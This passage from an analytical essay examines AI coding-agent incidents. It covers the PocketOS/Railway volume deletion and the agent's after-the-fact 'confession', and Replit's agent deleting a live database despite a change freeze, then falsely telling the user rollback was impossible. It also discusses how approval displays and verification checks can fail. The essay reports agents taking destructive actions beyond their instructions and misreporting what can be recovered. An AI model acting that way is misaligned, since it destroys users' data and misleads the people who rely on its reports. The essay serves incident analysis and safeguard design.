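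Railway's statements about its backups also conflict. Within days of the PocketOS recovery, a customer who had accidentally reset a live database asked whether any copy existed at the infrastructure level (jersonch1, *Accidental prisma migrate reset on production DB*). Railway's support bot answered that the company kept no hidden snapshots or block-level backups beyond those that users set up. Abdelwahab's post describes such copies, though an offsite copy might have been useless for that reset. Railway's *Backups* still includes a warning that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. The warning may be out of date, or wiping may be a different operation from deleting.

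The new 48-hour delay created a smaller mismatch in the other direction, because a reply of "deleted" now comes two days before the volume is removed. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, a customer reported that a volume was still there after the interface had confirmed its deletion, and concluded that the deletion had failed. The request had worked, but the 48 hours had not passed. Another customer was confused in the same way in an August 2026 thread, *Detached volume cannot be deleted*, where the support bot added that nobody could shorten the wait. This is harmless for most customers, but someone who has to erase confidential data at once would be relying on a false statement.

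### Why the "confession" is weak evidence

After the agent carried out the deletion, Crane asked it why. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment, had not verified this, and had violated every principle it had been given. Crane presents this answer as the agent "on the record", and many news reports quoted it.

The answer shows what the model wrote when an angry user asked it to explain a disaster. By then the conversation contained the failed outcome, the agent's instructions and the question. A model can compose a plausible explanation from these without any access to what led to the earlier call. At least three different histories fit the same text:

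- The agent predicted that only test data would go, and was wrong.
- It made no prediction about other environments at all.
- It predicted that live data might go, and sent the request anyway.

Better information would help in the first case and a required check of the target in the second, while the third needs a control that the agent cannot bypass. The agent could have written the same confession in all three cases, so nobody can use it to choose among these remedies. A statement recorded before the call, as Sato's draft requires, could at least not have been fitted to the outcome.

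Parts of the confession fit poorly with other facts. The agent called the deletion "the most destructive, irreversible action possible", yet Railway reversed it within days. The agent also quoted a rule it said it had broken, but that rule forbids destructive *Git* commands unless the user asks for them, and the deletion was not a Git command. Whoever wrote the rule would surely have wanted it to cover deleting volumes too, but a program that enforced it literally would have allowed the request.

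Crane concludes that instructions in a prompt are only advice, and that enforcement belongs in the provider's interface and token system. The known facts support this even without the confession. The request was valid, the token was too broad, and Railway's interface carried out the request without delay.

### A false "impossible" at Replit

In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a freeze on changes and, as SFist (2025) reported, told the agent to "always show all proposed changes before implementing." The agent deleted the live database anyway. According to Fortune (2025), the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

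The freeze and the instruction were only text in a conversation, and no other program enforced them. Replit did not yet automatically separate the development database from the live one, so a mistake in development could affect live data.

Lemkin then asked about recovery. By his account, quoted by LatestLY, the agent told him that Replit's rollback did not support databases, that recovery was impossible in this case, and that it had destroyed all versions of the database. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. (A *Fast Company* article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit with recovering the data, but the reports agree that the data came back.)

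Replit's introductory documentation, a source independent of the agent, already stated that a rollback also reverts database changes, as The Stack pointed out. The Stack suggested that Lemkin should have read the manual and that "production" was a grand word for a quickly built pet project. That criticism is fair up to a point, but an agent that answers questions about a product is partly a substitute for the manual, and many users will treat it as one.

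A false claim that an action is irreversible is often a safe error before the action, because it leads to an extra prompt or a refusal. After the action, it can do real damage. A user who believes deleted data is gone for good stops looking for it, starts rebuilding by hand and may write new data over the old. With an undo window like Railway's, a user who believes this for three days loses the chance to undo the deletion.

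False claims of this kind also spread. Analytics India Magazine reported that the operation could not be reversed and cited as confirmation the agent's own logs, which were not a separate source. When Lemkin asked the agent to rate its behavior, it gave itself 95 out of 100 on what Tom's Hardware called the data catastrophe scale, although the data was recoverable.

Lemkin later told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent's statement. Testing a claim that something is impossible usually takes little effort, but it needs some care here because the rollback that The Stack describes discards everything done after the checkpoint, including the user's own edits and the context of the conversation with the agent. Anyone who tries it should first save later work, and the messages that show what the agent did, somewhere the rollback won't affect.

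Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced several changes, including separating the databases, which limits what the agent can damage, and a planning mode that lets users discuss changes without making any. Replit also said it would require its agents to consult the company's internal documentation. That would help only if the agent had merely lacked information about the rollback feature.

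### A signing screen that showed something else

In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, by the FBI's estimate. No AI agent was involved. The transfer required several people's signatures, and the thieves had tampered with the web page on which the signers reviewed it. The page displayed a routine transaction while the signers' devices signed a different one. Nobody could recall the transfer once the signers had approved it.

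Adding signers did not help because they all relied on the same display. The equivalent for an agent would be a host that shows three managers a summary written by the agent and counts their approvals as three independent checks. Software that neither the agent nor an attacker controls has to generate the display from the request that will actually run. Ideally, a second device decodes the same request separately, so that an attacker has to compromise both.

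### Checking a drive before sending it to Mars

In December 2025, NASA's Perseverance rover made two drives on Mars along routes planned by Anthropic's Claude, an AI model. It drove about 210 meters on December 8 and about 246 meters two days later. Claude used orbital images and slope data to choose a series of points for the rover to drive through, a task rover operators normally do by hand.

A rover that gets stuck in sand may stay there, and signals take minutes to reach it, so nobody on Earth can stop a bad drive in time. Engineers therefore had to check the commands before sending them. NASA reported that engineers at its Jet Propulsion Laboratory ran the commands through a *digital twin*, a virtual replica of the rover, and verified more than 500,000 telemetry variables to make sure the commands were compatible with the rover's flight software.

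People also reviewed the routes and, according to Anthropic, made only minor changes. In one place, the drivers divided the route more finely because images from the rover's own cameras, which the model had not seen, gave a clearer view of sand ripples on both sides of a narrow passage. A twin that checks whether commands suit the software would not necessarily have found this problem.

The rover completed both drives, but this is weak evidence that the checks helped, because no rover drove the unchecked routes for comparison.

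### What collections of incidents add

Several organizations collect reports of AI incidents, but their entries are only as accurate and current as the articles they draw on. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists "significant data loss" but doesn't mention that the data was recovered. AI Incident Database's *Railway API* mentions that Railway helped recover the data, but a report in the same database still describes PocketOS as running on its three-month-old backup. A researcher counting permanent losses from such entries could classify this case either way, depending on which text they read first.

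Other cases have too little evidence to classify. The September 2026 report that Claude Code deleted 48,000 files should count as an unconfirmed allegation. To learn anything from such a report about what agents declare before they act, a reader would need the command that ran, any prompt the user saw, and a record of the folder before and after.

The most systematic collection is the set of 290 reports of file damage in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. It can show what kinds of accident occur, which is valuable to anyone designing a check. It cannot show how risky a practice is. Automatic approval was a factor in 80 of the 290 reports, or 28%, which sounds like evidence against it. But the risk also depends on how many sessions use automatic approval. If that share is *u*, and people report accidents equally often in both groups, the risk per session with automatic approval, relative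 to the risk without it, is

(80 / 210) ÷ (u / (1 − u))

| Sessions with automatic approval | Relative risk |
|---|---|
| 10% | 3.4 times as high |
| 25% | 1.1 times as high |
| 50% | 0.4 times as high |

The same 80 reports could therefore mean that automatic approval is dangerous, makes almost no difference or is safer than asking. Anthropic says a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips prompts, which would suggest that it makes almost no difference, but the 290 reports and those sessions do not come from the same group of users.

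The assumption that agents' and people's errors are reported equally is also doubtful. Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views within days, while the customer who had sent the same call to the wrong volume eleven days earlier got one substantive reply on a support forum. That customer described the deletion as their own mistake, as did the customer who reset a live database while setting up a demo. People make these errors too, so the PocketOS case alone cannot show that agents make them more often. To compare the two, we would need to know how many deletions people and agents each carried out on similar systems, and how many of each were wrong.

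Accidents that a check prevented are the hardest to find. A Railway customer who deletes the wrong volume and restores it an hour later has little reason to post about it, and journalists won't cover it. Railway could count how many deletions its customers reverse within 48 hours, but that would leave out customers who saw the volume's name in time and didn't delete it.
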